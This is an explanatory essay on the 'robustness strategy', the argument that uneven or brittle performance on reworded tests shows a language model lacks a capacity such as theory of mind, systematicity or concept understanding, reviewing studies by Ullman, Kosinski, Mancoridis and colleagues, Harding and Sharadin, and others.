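# The robustness strategy: inferring from uneven task performance that a language model lacks a mental capacity

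## What is the robustness strategy?

The robustness strategy is a way of arguing that a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, lacks a mental capacity it seems to have, such as understanding a concept. For example, a model may do well on a test of reasoning about other people's beliefs, but start to get answers wrong when researchers reword the questions or swap in new examples. Users of the strategy infer from the wrong answers that the right ones were poor evidence of the capacity. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) named the strategy in *Deflating Deflationism*, which sets it out mainly to criticise it.

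They introduce the strategy with the example of a student who does well on a tutor's arithmetic tests. The tutor concludes that the student has properly learned the basic operations, but then finds out that the same student scores at chance on tests set by other instructors. A grasp of arithmetic would explain the good marks, but it makes the bad ones very hard to explain, because a sum does not get harder when a different person writes it down. So the tutor looks for an explanation for both. Maybe the student was cheating, or maybe the tutor had been reusing questions and the student had memorised the answers. Either would lead to success on this tutor's tests and failure on everyone else's. The tutor still accepts that the early answers were right, but has changed their mind about how the student got them.

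### The terms

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in a text. Millière and Buckner (2026) describe two stages of training in *The Philosophy of Language Models*. In pretraining, developers adjust the network's weights on a body of text, often trillions of words long, until the network can continue text plausibly. In posttraining, they tune it on example conversations and on people's rankings of its answers, so that people can talk to it.

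Comparing a language model to a memorising student is natural because the model is trained on so much text. That text probably includes well-known psychological tests and their answers. Researchers call it data contamination when training data contain test items or close copies of them. But models do more than look up stored replies. Millière and Buckner point out that they produce text found nowhere in their training data and that their capacity to memorise is limited. The more serious sceptical position, as they describe it, is that models do well on tasks close enough to their training examples and become unreliable on tasks less like them. Sceptics support this position with cases in which a superficial change to a task makes performance collapse.

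Deflationism is the view that it is a mistake to attribute mental states or capacities to language models, either any at all or those of one kind. Inflationism is the view that at least some such attributions are accurate or appropriate. Few people hold either view about every mental state and capacity. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, for instance, are deflationists about understanding the meaning of language, and Anders Søgaard is an inflationist about it. Someone can agree with either side and have no opinion on whether a model has desires.

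Cognitive scientists distinguish performance from competence, and Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, define both without assuming anything human. Performance is how well a system's observed behaviour meets the standard of success on a task. Competence is the internal ability to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student who cheats performs well without competence, while a student who knows the material but panics in the exam performs badly despite having it. Millière and Rathkopf complain that people who study language models are quick to suspect that a model has succeeded without competence, but hardly ever consider that a model might have the competence and still fail.

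Credence is degree of belief, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. A tutor with credence 0.9 that the student can do arithmetic is nearly sure of it. Inference to the best explanation means accepting a hypothesis, or raising one's credence in it, because it would explain the evidence better than its rivals would. Grzankowski and colleagues mention parsimony, informativeness, explanatory power and fit with the rest of human knowledge as qualities that can make an explanation better. The tutor reasoned this way twice. The first inference led to the conclusion that the student understood arithmetic, and the second overturned it because new evidence had changed which explanation was best.

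### The three steps

In plain words, the argument of Grzankowski and colleagues runs as follows.

1. If a model has some capacity C, it should succeed robustly on every type of task that C is enough to solve.
2. The model fails at some task of that type.
3. So we should lower our credence that the model has C, since C no longer best explains the successes the model did have.

Keeling, Grzankowski and colleagues (2025) describe the strategy in the same words in the abstract for a version of their paper due to appear in *Minds and Machines*.

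A typical use of the strategy concerns theory of mind, the ability to attribute mental states such as beliefs and desires to others and reason about them. In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, Ullman (2023) found that small changes to stories about mistaken beliefs caused GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI chatbot model, to answer incorrectly, and concluded that the model had probably not acquired theory of mind.

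The argument only works if C is enough to solve the tasks in the first step, provided the system can also read the question and reply. Writing a good detective novel takes reasoning about what the characters believe, but it also takes plotting and a feel for prose, so a model that writes a bad one might still reason well about beliefs.

Read strictly, the first two steps support a stronger conclusion than the third. If having C guaranteed success on every such task, a single failure would show that the model lacks C, and our credence that it has C should fall to zero or close to it. Grzankowski and colleagues draw a weaker conclusion, so "should succeed" must mean that we expect a model with C to succeed, while allowing for occasional failures. The strength of the argument depends on how firm that expectation is.

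The evidence about the student is also stronger than the evidence in the second step. The student scores at chance on other instructors' tests, whereas the second step involves only one failed task. No tutor would suspect cheating if a student failed a single test after getting full marks on all the others. The comparison supports the argument best when a model fails often and in a pattern, for example whenever the wording differs from that of a published test.

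### The presumption it is meant to defeat

Grzankowski and colleagues present the strategy as a response to the default view that one may take something to have a mind if it behaves as though it does, until there is reason not to. They borrow an example from the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad. Someone who had exchanged letters with a pen-pal for a lifetime would not need to see the pen-pal to conclude that a mind was writing the letters. If the pen-pal turned out to be a machine, it would be arbitrary to withdraw the conclusion for that reason alone. The conclusion is still open to defeaters, which are considerations that remove or weaken the support that evidence gives to a belief. Robustness failures are supposed to be defeaters.

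Many people treat chatbots as having minds, or at least take the idea seriously. Shevlin (2026), in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, cites a study in which roughly two thirds of participants gave ChatGPT a greater than zero chance of having conscious experiences, and a survey of more than 3,000 people in seventy countries in which about a third had at some point believed that their chatbot was conscious. The first figure would include anyone who thought consciousness very unlikely but possible, and popular opinion can be wrong, as Grzankowski and colleagues acknowledge. Shevlin's better argument is that people can predict what an assistant will reply by treating it as a helpful agent with beliefs and goals. One explanation of their success is that the model has states somewhat like these.

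That argument also shows why failures matter. Saying that a model has theory of mind is informative because it implies that the model will solve other problems about what people think. Each problem it fails to solve counts against using the ascription to predict its behaviour. The pen-pal had a lifetime of letters to go on, which is a very wide sample of tasks, and the default was persuasive partly because the behaviour had held up for so long. Someone who accepts the default can therefore hardly call robustness irrelevant.

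Ullman argues for the opposite default. People see faces in clouds and have attributed intentions to the wind, he writes, so we should begin by presuming strongly that a language model has not spontaneously developed theory of mind. Grzankowski and colleagues think that denying mindedness at the outset would be chauvinism unless we have some special reason to distrust appearances. Ullman's observation looks like such a reason, at least in part. If people readily see minds where there are none, their impression that a chatbot has one deserves less trust, though a chatbot, unlike a cloud or the wind, can answer follow-up questions. The choice of default affects how much the robustness strategy has to accomplish. For someone who starts with Ullman's presumption, a failed test mostly confirms what they already thought, so the strategy is most needed against people who were impressed by the model's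 successes.

### Undercutting evidence and showing absence

Suppose the tutor finds the answer key in the student's bag. The good marks now show very little, because the student would have got them with or without knowing arithmetic. Philosophers say that the answer key undercuts the evidence, meaning that it breaks the link between the marks and the conclusion that the student knows arithmetic, but isn't evidence that the student doesn't. If the tutor instead gave the student a quiet room and plenty of time, and watched them fail to add seven and five, that would be evidence that the student doesn't know arithmetic.

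The third step, as Grzankowski and colleagues word it, lowers credence because C is no longer the best explanation of the successes. That reason alone can only return credence to roughly where it stood before the model passed anything. For credence to fall further, the failure must itself be evidence of absence, meaning that it is more likely in a model without the capacity than in a model with it. The student's chance-level scores on other people's tests both undercut the earlier successes and give evidence of absence. A single wrong answer from a model may do little of either. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, state as a general rule that no individual test result, pass or fail, proves whether a capacity is present.

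The robustness strategy differs from what Grzankowski and colleagues call the etiological strategy, which argues from how developers trained or built a model, often in the form "it is just a next-token predictor". Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025), in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, criticise the etiological strategy for not specifying which critical capacities the model lacks, or not supporting the claim that it lacks them. The robustness strategy needs no premise about how a model was trained or how it works, but it no longer applies once the model stops failing.

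### Who argues this way

The standard statement of the strategy comes from people who think it is weaker than its users suppose, though they accept that it can in principle help show what a model can do. Researchers who report failures seldom set out their reasoning step by step, and they often claim less than the word "deflationism" suggests. Ullman, for example, denied that GPT-3.5 had theory of mind but held that any human mental ability could in principle exist in silicon. He based his denial on several altered stories, which makes his case closer to the student's than a single failed task would be.

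Other denials are just as limited. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (2026) disputes the systematicity of one network, which Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni had trained to learn small invented languages from a few examples. Systematicity is the property by which anyone who understands "Jerry loves Paul" can also understand "Paul loves Jerry". The network sometimes interpreted a string correctly and then failed on a minor modification of it. The paper also remarks that there may be nothing "mere" about predicting the next word of a natural language, so it is hardly a case against machine minds in general. *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026), a thesis on tests of whether a model can tell which expressions refer to the same thing, reaches a broader conclusion. It reports that models with high scores handled concepts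 inconsistently, and concludes that they lack a key component of robust, human-like understanding, though this still leaves open whether they have beliefs.

Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, treat robust dispositions to act as a necessary component of folk psychology, the everyday scheme of beliefs and desires. On that view, erratic behaviour could be evidence that a model lacks beliefs and desires altogether, not just a particular capacity. They find some evidence in the models' favour, particularly from game-like settings, but judge the data inconclusive.

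### Where it can be challenged

The first step assumes that having a capacity means showing it across many tasks. How many tasks, and which ones, depends on how finely one defines the capacity. Grzankowski and colleagues call this the specificity problem. It is a difficulty for both sides, because a definition can be strict enough to exclude almost any machine or loose enough to include a chess computer.

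The second step is a factual claim that can go out of date. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) tested four models and found that the stronger ones handled rewordings that kept a question's meaning well, though older models often got these wrong. All four did badly on questions with an impossible premise, computing an answer instead of pointing out the impossibility. A critic can also question whether the failed task required only C.

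Most of the dispute is about the move to the third step. A model may have the capacity but perform badly because of auxiliary factors, such as an extra demand hidden in the task or too little computation before the answer, just as nerves can spoil a student's exam. People also make predictable mistakes in reasoning, and nobody concludes from these that people cannot reason. Two other questions are how far a test must differ from the training data before success on it is evidence of the capacity, and what to conclude when a later model passes a test that an earlier one failed. Someone who accepts all three steps must still decide how much to lower their credence that the model has the capacity, since the argument as stated doesn't include a number.

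## Why should a capacity show itself across many tasks?

Ullman gives an imaginary case that supports the first step of the robustness strategy. Someone says that a machine has learned to multiply, but others suspect that it has only memorised questions and their answers. The machine gets 100 questions like 5 × 5 and 3 × 7 right, then fails completely on 213 × 261. Its average is above 99 percent, but Ullman thinks averaging these results would be a mistake. A general method of multiplying would work on larger numbers too, so the failure suggests that the machine never learned one.

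Easy questions can't show whether a machine multiplies by looking up answers in a table or by using a general method. There are 100 ways to pair one digit from 0 to 9 with another, so a table with 100 entries would cover all of single-digit multiplication. A machine with the table and a machine with a general method would both get every small product right, however many we asked for. They should perform differently on 213 × 261, so one answer there can matter more than all the others together. The kind of mistake matters too. The right answer is 55,593. An answer of 55,493 would suggest long multiplication with a carrying error, whereas an answer of 40 would not suggest any method.

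*What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, by the philosophers Harding and Sharadin, describes a similar case. BERT, an early language model from Google, scored highly on tests of whether a conclusion follows from some premises. In 2019, McCoy and colleagues suspected that it was relying on shortcuts, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. They wrote new examples on which the shortcuts give the wrong answer, and BERT did worse on them. This is better evidence than failure on a single hard sum, because the researchers had a specific rival explanation for BERT's high scores and used it to predict where the model would fail.

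Even many successes would not rule out every rival explanation. In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) apply to language models an argument that the philosopher Saul Kripke found in Wittgenstein. The argument concerns a person who has never added a number as large as 57. All their past sums fit addition, but they also fit "quus", a rule that gives the same answer as addition when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. The past sums don't show which rule the person was following. Barman and colleagues conclude that success on a finite set of tests, even unfamiliar ones, doesn't establish that a model has learned the general rule.

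People have also done only finitely many sums, so a finite record can't be a reason to doubt models in particular. Barman and colleagues report Kripke's answer, which was that a community keeps correcting its members' use of a word. They reply that a model taking a test only has to match a fixed list of right answers. That may be a real difference, but nobody checks people's understanding against a whole community either. In practice, a tester looks for questions to which the plausible rival rules give different answers, and ignores rules as odd as quus.

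### Thoughts made of reusable parts

Gareth Evans's generality constraint, proposed in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), gives one reason to expect a capacity to extend across cases. Evans held that if someone can think that a is F, they must also have the concepts needed to think that a is G, for every property G of which they have a conception. For example, someone who can think that Ann is tired, and who knows what it is to be rich, can also think that Ann is rich. On this view, thinking that Ann is tired takes two abilities, one for thinking about Ann and one for thinking of things as tired, and a person can use each of them in other thoughts.

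Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn made a related claim in 1988, when they argued that human thought is systematic. They were arguing against connectionism, the theory that explains the mind as a neural network. Michael Goodale and Salvador Mascarenhas restate the argument in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*. Anyone who understands "Ann introduced Bill to Claire" also understands "Bill introduced Claire to Ann". This is easy to explain if the mind represents the first sentence as a relation with three places, written I(a, b, c), because whatever can build that formula from its parts can also build I(b, c, a). A neural network might represent the whole sentence without having separate parts for Ann, Bill and Claire, so its ability to represent the first sentence doesn't guarantee that it can represent the second.

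Fodor and Pylyshyn allowed that a network could behave systematically, but they denied that being a network explains why minds always do. Goodale and Mascarenhas illustrate the difference with a language that has only four sentences: aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. A system that stored all four as a list would pass any test of the language without analysing the sentences into parts, so perfect behaviour doesn't prove that a system has the parts. Failing to produce one of the sentences is more informative, because a system that did have the parts should be able to produce all four.

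This gives the robustness strategy some of the support it needs. But Evans, Fodor and Pylyshyn were writing about which thoughts a thinker can have, not which questions the thinker will answer correctly. Someone who understands every sentence about Ann, Bill and Claire may still misread one. The argument also concerns new arrangements of the same parts, so it gives a strong reason to expect success when a tester swaps two names, but a much weaker one when the new task only shares a general topic with the old one.

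Lake and Baroni reported in *Nature* in 2023 that their network for learning invented languages met the systematicity challenge. Goodale and Mascarenhas tested the version that Lake and Baroni described as perfectly systematic. In each language, some nonsense words name coloured discs and others are instructions for arranging them. After a few worked examples, the network must interpret a new string. One colour word appears only by itself in the examples, so the network must combine it with the instruction words for the first time.

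If we replace the nonsense words with English, "red surround blue" means red, blue, red, and "blue thrice" means three blue discs. "X after Y" means Y and then X, so "red surround blue after blue thrice" should give blue, blue, blue, red, blue, red. Goodale and Mascarenhas tried this string with every assignment of words to colours, and the network gave the right answer in 1,993 of 4,320 trials, or 46 percent. When they shuffled the worked examples, which should make no difference, it was right in 64 percent. If answers based on another possible grouping of the words also counted as right, the two figures would be 70 and 86 percent.

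Lake and Baroni had tested almost the same string, with blue in place of red, and the network had interpreted it correctly. But the right answer to that string is six blue discs, so a mistake about the order of the colours could not have shown up.

Other changes exposed more failures:

- On 100 randomly generated strings, the network was right under every assignment of words to colours for 51 strings, right under some assignments for 24, and never right for 25.
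- On the string with red in it, accuracy was 62 percent when the new colour was green and 16 percent when it was yellow.
- The network could learn an instruction to repeat a disc between two and eight times, the range it had met in training, but could not learn to repeat it nine times, or even once.
- Goodale and Mascarenhas also trained a new network without any rules of length four. It could not reliably learn such rules afterwards, although it had seen shorter and longer ones.

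The results for yellow are the hardest to attribute to the difficulty of the task, because yellow discs are no harder to arrange than green ones. Goodale and Mascarenhas did not test people on the new strings, but they strongly suspect that people would do better. It is hard to imagine someone who learns to repeat a disc three times and five times but not four. Still, the network is small, and Lake and Baroni trained it for a single kind of puzzle. Its failures show that a system can look systematic on a handful of test strings without being systematic, but we can't infer from them whether a chatbot has the same weakness.

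### When a model counts as able to do something

The generality constraint concerns what should follow from having a concept. Harding and Sharadin give an account of what it means for a model to be able to do something, such as add, translate or summarise. They adapt an old philosophical analysis of human abilities, on which someone is able to do whatever they would succeed at if they tried. They don't want to assume that models literally try to do things, so they say that a model is able to do X if there are some background conditions under which, across a range of questions, its output reliably succeeds at X whenever aiming at X is the best explanation of that output. The background conditions include the wording of the prompt and the method of choosing each token from the model's predictions.

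The clause about explanation deals with answers that are right by coincidence. Suppose a user writes, "Whatever I ask, output 57. What is 23 + 34?" The model's reply of 57 is correct, but it isn't evidence that the model can add. Harding and Sharadin propose checking such cases with perturbations, small changes to the test item. If the model is adding, its answer should change when the user replaces 23 with 24, but not when the user replaces "+" with "plus". A model that is only following the instruction to output 57 will still say 57 after the first number changes, which shows that its original answer was not an attempt at addition.

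To find out whether a model can do X, Harding and Sharadin would ask it many questions about X under several sets of background conditions. They would discard every output that fails the check for being an attempt. The model can do X if and only if the remaining outputs are reliably right under at least one set of conditions.

This is a problem for the robustness strategy, because deflationists usually count it against a model when its answer changes after a harmless rewording. Harding and Sharadin would often discard that answer rather than count it as a failure, because the model was not attempting the task. A model also needs only one set of suitable conditions to count as able, so failing under one wording is never enough to show that it is unable. A critic would have to rule out every such set of conditions. Harding and Sharadin say that a performance failure does not entail that the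 underlying competence is absent.

A generous account of ability could make it too easy for a model to qualify. If the tester discards nearly all of a model's answers, the model might count as able to multiply because it gets a few small products right. Harding and Sharadin warn against drawing conclusions when a model seems to attempt a task on only a very narrow range of questions. This warning would apply to Ullman's machine. So a deflationist can use the number of discarded answers as evidence that a model lacks the ability.

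The perturbation check also tests only behaviour, so, as Harding and Sharadin concede, it can't separate two capacities that would lead to the same answers under all conditions. They suggest that understanding meaning and merely being sensitive to which words occur together may be two such capacities. If a model passed every version of an addition test, the deflationist could still say that it adds without understanding numbers.

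### Potemkin understanding

In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue that teachers can reasonably rely on short tests because people misunderstand concepts in a small number of predictable ways. For example, if a student can accurately define a haiku as a poem of three lines with five, seven and five syllables, a teacher will usually be satisfied that the student knows what a haiku is, without asking about thousands of poems. A student who believes that the middle line has eight syllables will get haikus wrong in the same way each time, so one good question will reveal the mistake.

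They formalize this by considering all the strings of text relevant to a concept, including possible definitions and examples. An interpretation of the concept is a function f that assigns 1 to each string it treats as valid and 0 to each string it treats as invalid. Exactly one interpretation, f*, is correct. Let H be the set of interpretations that people can have, which contains f* and the various human misunderstandings. A keystone set is a smallest set of strings such that the only interpretation in H that classifies them all correctly is f*.

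Let L be the set of interpretations that language models can have. If L is the same as H, the keystone questions test understanding in models just as they do in people. But L might include a misunderstanding that no person would have, and a model with that misunderstanding might answer every keystone question correctly. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages supposedly built to impress visitors. Each string that such a model gets wrong is a potemkin.

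They conclude that tests designed for people are valid for models only if models misunderstand things in the ways people do. But the argument requires only that no misunderstanding in L leads to correct answers on all of the keystone questions. A model could have very strange misunderstandings that an ordinary exam happened to catch. In practice, exams may still miss models' misunderstandings, because examiners choose questions to catch the mistakes that students make and have no reason to think about any others.

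To look for potemkins, Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases. The keystone question asked for a definition, and the models gave a correct one 94.2 percent of the time. To test whether each model could also use the concept, the researchers asked it to say whether an example was an instance, to generate an instance that met extra constraints, and to edit an example so that it became or stopped being an instance. They counted only results for concepts that the model had defined correctly.

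The overall potemkin rates were 0.55 for classifying, 0.40 for generating and 0.40 for editing. A model that guesses on a yes-or-no question will be wrong half the time, so the researchers doubled the error rate for classifying, and only for classifying, to make guessing score 1. The models therefore misclassified about 27.5 percent of the examples and got about 40 percent of the generating and editing tasks wrong.

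They also tested whether the models were consistent with themselves by asking each model to produce an example or a non-example of a concept, and then asking it in a separate query whether the text it had written was an example. They added two models to this test, o1-mini and o3-mini. The average incoherence score was 0.22. This score is again double the actual rate, so the models contradicted themselves about 11 percent of the time. GPT-4o scored 0.64 and o3-mini only 0.03. These contradictions are a problem for the framework as well as for the models, because if GPT-4o writes a slant rhyme and then denies that it is one, it does not seem to have a single interpretation f to compare with f*.

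In another experiment, a model that had answered an exam question correctly wrote five related questions, answered them, and then graded its own answers. About 31 percent of its grades differed from the expected grades, a rate the researchers double and report as 0.62. They call this a lower bound on potemkins because a model can also approve a wrong answer undetected. But it is a lower bound only if every conflict shows that the model misunderstood the concept, and a slip in arithmetic or overly strict grading would also produce a conflict.

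A critic on the forum LessWrong, in *Let's look at another "LLMs lack true understanding" paper*, objects that students often memorise definitions without being able to apply them. If so, a definition isn't a keystone even for people. Mancoridis and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. In a simulation, they counted a model as passing only if it defined the concept and also classified several examples correctly, and this stricter test led to only modest improvements on further questions. So the results do not depend entirely on definitions being easy to memorise.

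The critic's other, more serious complaint is that Mancoridis and colleagues never gave the tasks to people. They offer selected examples of mistakes that someone who understood the concept would not make, but these don't show how often people would fail on the full set. The critic guesses that the human failure rate would be well below 20 or 30 percent and accepts that the paper is some evidence that models generalise badly. The critic's post also halves all three potemkin rates, although the researchers had doubled only one, which makes the models look better at generating and editing than they were.

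Some of the failures may also reflect doubtful marking. For psychological biases, the models had to decide whether posts from a Reddit forum showed biases such as naive cynicism, the assumption that other people's motives are more selfish than one's own. The doubled error rates here ranged from 0.62 to 0.82, which is not far from guessing. Three psychologists judged each case, and the majority decided the right answer. Whether a stranger's post is cynical is often debatable, and a model that gave the same answer as an outvoted psychologist was marked wrong.

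All seven models date from 2024 or early 2025, and nobody seems to have retested their successors. Related work suggests that newer models are still better at stating something than at acting on it. *Scaffolding the Strategist* (2026), which studied how models reason about simulated markets, reports that GPT-4.1-mini acted correctly in one of 135 judgements, though it stated the relevant knowledge correctly in 19 to 33 percent of cases, depending on the prompt. The newer GPT-5-mini acted correctly in 7 to 26 percent. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) found that even the best models of last spring had a gap between their grasp of logic and their ability to write proofs in the exact syntax of an unfamiliar formal language. Neither study used the Potemkin questions, so we can't tell from them whether the rates of 0.55 and 0.40 have fallen.

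### Two readings of "suffices"

Grzankowski and colleagues word the first step to cover "any type of task for which possession of C suffices". "Suffices" can be read in two ways. On a strict reading, C is enough for the task by itself. On a qualified reading, C is enough when the system also has the other abilities the task requires and nothing interferes.

On the strict reading, a single failure shows that a model lacks the capacity. The Potemkin framework is strict in this way because it defines understanding a concept as having the interpretation f*, which is right about every string. If a model misjudges whether one poem is a haiku, its interpretation is not f*. By the same standard, a poet who once miscounted the syllables in a line would not understand what a haiku is.

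Also, probably no capacity suffices for a task by itself. To answer 213 × 261, a system has to read the numerals, keep track of intermediate results and write down the answer, as well as know how to multiply. If "suffices" is read strictly, there are no tasks for which a capacity C suffices, so a model can never fail at one. A defender could avoid this by including in C everything the task requires, so that C becomes the ability to get the right answer whatever the circumstances. A failure would then show that the model lacks C. But saying that a model has C would only mean that it gets the answers right, which doesn't explain why it does. The robustness strategy is an argument about the best explanation of a model's successes, so it needs a C that could explain them.

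The qualified reading avoids both problems. It also fits the cautious wording of the third step, and Grzankowski and colleagues say that an isolated failure is rarely enough to rule out a capacity that we otherwise have good reason to attribute. But on this reading, a failure shows only that something was missing, which may have been C, one of the other abilities, or the right conditions.

Barman and colleagues gave models an explicit rule for adding two numbers digit by digit and asked them to apply it to numbers of increasing length. Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download), got 90 percent of the sums right with five-digit numbers and 39 percent with thirty-five-digit numbers. Accuracy could fall this way even if the model had grasped the rule and was following it, with the same small chance of slipping at every digit. To get 90 percent of the five-digit sums right,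 it would have to get each digit right about 98 percent of the time. At that rate, it would get about 48 percent of the thirty-five-digit sums right. With only 100 sums at each length, 39 percent is not clearly different from 48.

Llama-3.1-70B, another open-weight model, did much worse. Its accuracy fell from 82 percent to zero, while the same calculation would predict about 25 percent, so a constant rate of slips can't fully explain the drop. There is also reason to doubt that Qwen3-32B was following the rule. Barman and colleagues asked the models to write out every step, and only 24 of Qwen3-32B's 90 correct five-digit sums came with a correct record of the steps. This is better evidence that the model wasn't following the rule than its falling score is, even though it comes from correct sums.

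On the qualified reading, a failure is the strongest evidence of a missing capacity when the failed task demands nothing beyond what the passed tasks did. Switching between yellow and green discs adds almost no demands, but many of the Potemkin tasks demand more. DeepSeek-R1 misclassified only about 9 percent of the examples from game theory, but failed at about 63 percent of the game theory problems that asked it to generate an example. One of these problems asked for a three-by-three table of payoffs with an exact number of Pareto optimal outcomes, meaning outcomes in which no player could do better without another doing worse. The prompt could also forbid using any number twice. Someone who understands Pareto optimality could still fail to construct such a table.

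Barman and colleagues found a similar pattern when they asked models to turn a word problem into a formula and then use the formula on a matching problem with new numbers. Qwen3-32B wrote the correct formula for 191 of 214 problems. It then solved 181 of the 191 matching problems when the numbers were of ordinary size, but only 90 when they were much larger. The structure of the problems had not changed, so the extra failures are a better reason to doubt the model's arithmetic than its understanding of the problems.

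Ullman's example has the same weakness. Working out 213 × 261 takes nine single-digit products and several additions, while 3 × 7 takes one product that most people know by heart. Many people who can multiply would get 213 × 261 wrong without a pencil. If the machine also failed on 12 × 13, with room to write out its working, there would be much more reason to suspect that it had only memorised its answers.

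## Do language models fail when false-belief tests are slightly changed?

The second step of the robustness strategy is the factual claim that the model fails at a task the capacity should be enough to solve. People who make this claim about theory of mind usually rely on false-belief tasks, which ask what someone with a mistaken belief will think or do. Psychologists have given such tasks to young children since the 1980s. They use mistaken beliefs because a child could answer correctly about a true belief just by reporting the facts, without thinking about beliefs at all.

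### Two tests for children

In the unexpected-contents task, an experimenter shows a child a crayon box that turns out to hold sweets, and asks what another child, who hasn't looked inside, will think is in it. The right answer is crayons. In the unexpected-transfer task, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves it to a box. The child has to say where Sally will look for it, and the right answer is the basket.

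Early in 2023, the psychologist Michal Kosinski gave several language models written versions of two false-belief tasks. In one story, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". She can't see inside, and she reads the label. Kosinski gave the model the start of a sentence and recorded the probability it assigned to each possible next word. GPT-3.5 assigned 100 percent to "popcorn" when the sentence was about what Sam would see on opening the bag, and 99 percent to "chocolate" when it was about what she believed. In a transfer story, John puts a cat in a basket, and Mark moves it to a box while John is at school. GPT-3.5 assigned 98 percent to "basket", both for where John thinks the cat is and for where he will look for it.

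Kosinski concluded that the best models did as well as nine-year-olds. He argued that either these models have theory of mind or psychologists need to reconsider what their tests measure, and he favoured the first option.

His figures have changed. He first reported an average of 93 percent for GPT-3.5. Shapira, Levy and colleagues (2023), in *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*, reran his code and got 85 or 87.5 percent, depending on whether they counted right answers in an unexpected form. They also pointed out that all his stories involved false beliefs. His 2024 study included control trials to exclude simple shortcuts (Pang, Pang and colleagues, 2025, *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*). A research assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote its forty tasks, so that models could not have memorised them (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026, *Understanding Large Language Models*).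 GPT-4 solved 75 percent, about as many as six-year-olds do (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025, *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*). This result is still striking, but the model is newer and the children it matches are younger than in the first version.

### Ullman's eight variations

Ullman took one of Kosinski's stories for each task and changed it in four ways. He used the same version of GPT-3.5 and the same method of reading off probabilities. After each change, the character should no longer have the mistaken belief. For each prompt, the table gives the percentage probability of the answer that fits the old story, followed by that of the true contents or location. In the second prompt for the popcorn stories, Sam is delighted to have found the bag, and the model has to predict what she loves eating. In the second prompt for the cat stories, the model has to predict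 where the character will look.

| Change to the story | What the character believes | Second prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 1A. The bag is transparent | 95 / 0 | 36 / 58 |
| 1B. Sam cannot read | 98 / 0 | 78 / 15 |
| 1C. A friend whom Sam believes has told her it is popcorn | 97 / 2 | 81 / 13 |
| 1D. Sam filled the bag and wrote the label | 87 / 10 | 63 / 35 |
| 2A. The cat's containers are transparent | 94 / 0 | 90 / 2 |
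| 2B. The cat is on the containers, not in them | 97 / 0 | 74 / 25 |
| 2C. Mark has phoned John to say he will move the cat | 97 / 0 | 94 / 3 |
| 2D. The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | 99 / 1 | 54 / 43 |

GPT-3.5 favoured the old answer on 15 of the 16 prompts. Ullman suspected that it had learned a statistical pattern from stories like Sally and Anne's, in which people look for things where they no longer are. Variation 2D tests this suspicion well because Mark's belief is as easy to work out as John's. Mark put the cat in the box himself, and the story adds no glass chest or phone call. A model that had only learned the pattern would answer that Mark, too, expects to find the cat in the basket, and GPT-3.5 gave that answer a probability of 99 percent. When the question was where Mark will look, though, the probabilities were close to even.

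The correct answer is less clear for 1B. If Sam can neither read the label nor see into the bag, she has no more reason to believe it holds popcorn than chocolate. Ullman claims only that she should not believe it holds chocolate, so the model was wrong to give chocolate 98 percent but not wrong to give popcorn 0 percent.

Ullman also says that he tried more cases than he describes. This doesn't weaken his argument, because he wanted to show that failures exist and thinks that a telling failure should outweigh a good average. But it means that 15 out of 16 can't be used to estimate how often GPT-3.5 would fail on altered stories in general. He did not test people on the altered stories, relying instead on other research showing that young children understand, for instance, that someone can see into an open container.

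### The transparent bag

In the best-known variation, 1A, the bag is made of transparent plastic, and the story no longer includes the statement that Sam can't see inside. She finds the bag and reads the label, which is still "chocolate". She has to look at the bag to read the label, so she should notice the popcorn.

GPT-3.5's response to the first prompt barely changed when the bag was made transparent. The probability it gave to "chocolate" fell from 99 percent to 95 percent. Its response to the second prompt, about what Sam loves eating, changed much more. The probability of "chocolate" fell from 82 percent to 36 percent, while "popcorn" rose from 14 percent to 58 percent.

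These answers are inconsistent. If Sam thinks she has found a bag of chocolate, her delight doesn't suggest that she loves popcorn. GPT-3.5 may have taken account of what Sam could see when completing the sentence about her tastes, but not when completing the one about her beliefs. Or popcorn may have become more likely for a reason unrelated to Sam's point of view, such as the story's emphasis on what was visibly in the bag. We can't tell which from the probabilities for two sentences. But a tester who used only the first prompt would have concluded that the model ignored the transparent plastic, and might have passed the model after using only the second.

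In an earlier version of his paper, Ullman reported that the model gave the wrong answer to both prompts. He later traced the second result to an extra space he had accidentally typed before the sentence in which Sam finds the bag. Without that space, the model answered correctly. With it, the model's top answer was chocolate at 53 percent, against 39 percent for what must be popcorn, although the paper prints "chocolate" beside both numbers.

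Ullman tested too few versions of the story to expose the problem. Running the same text again would not have helped, because he had the model's probabilities, which already show what it would answer over thousands of repetitions. To find out what GPT-3.5 tends to say about transparent bags, a tester needs several versions that differ in ways no reader would care about, such as spacing, names and the kind of food. The result for the first prompt looks safer, because the extra space moved the second prompt's figures by less than 20 points, too little to overturn a lead of 95.

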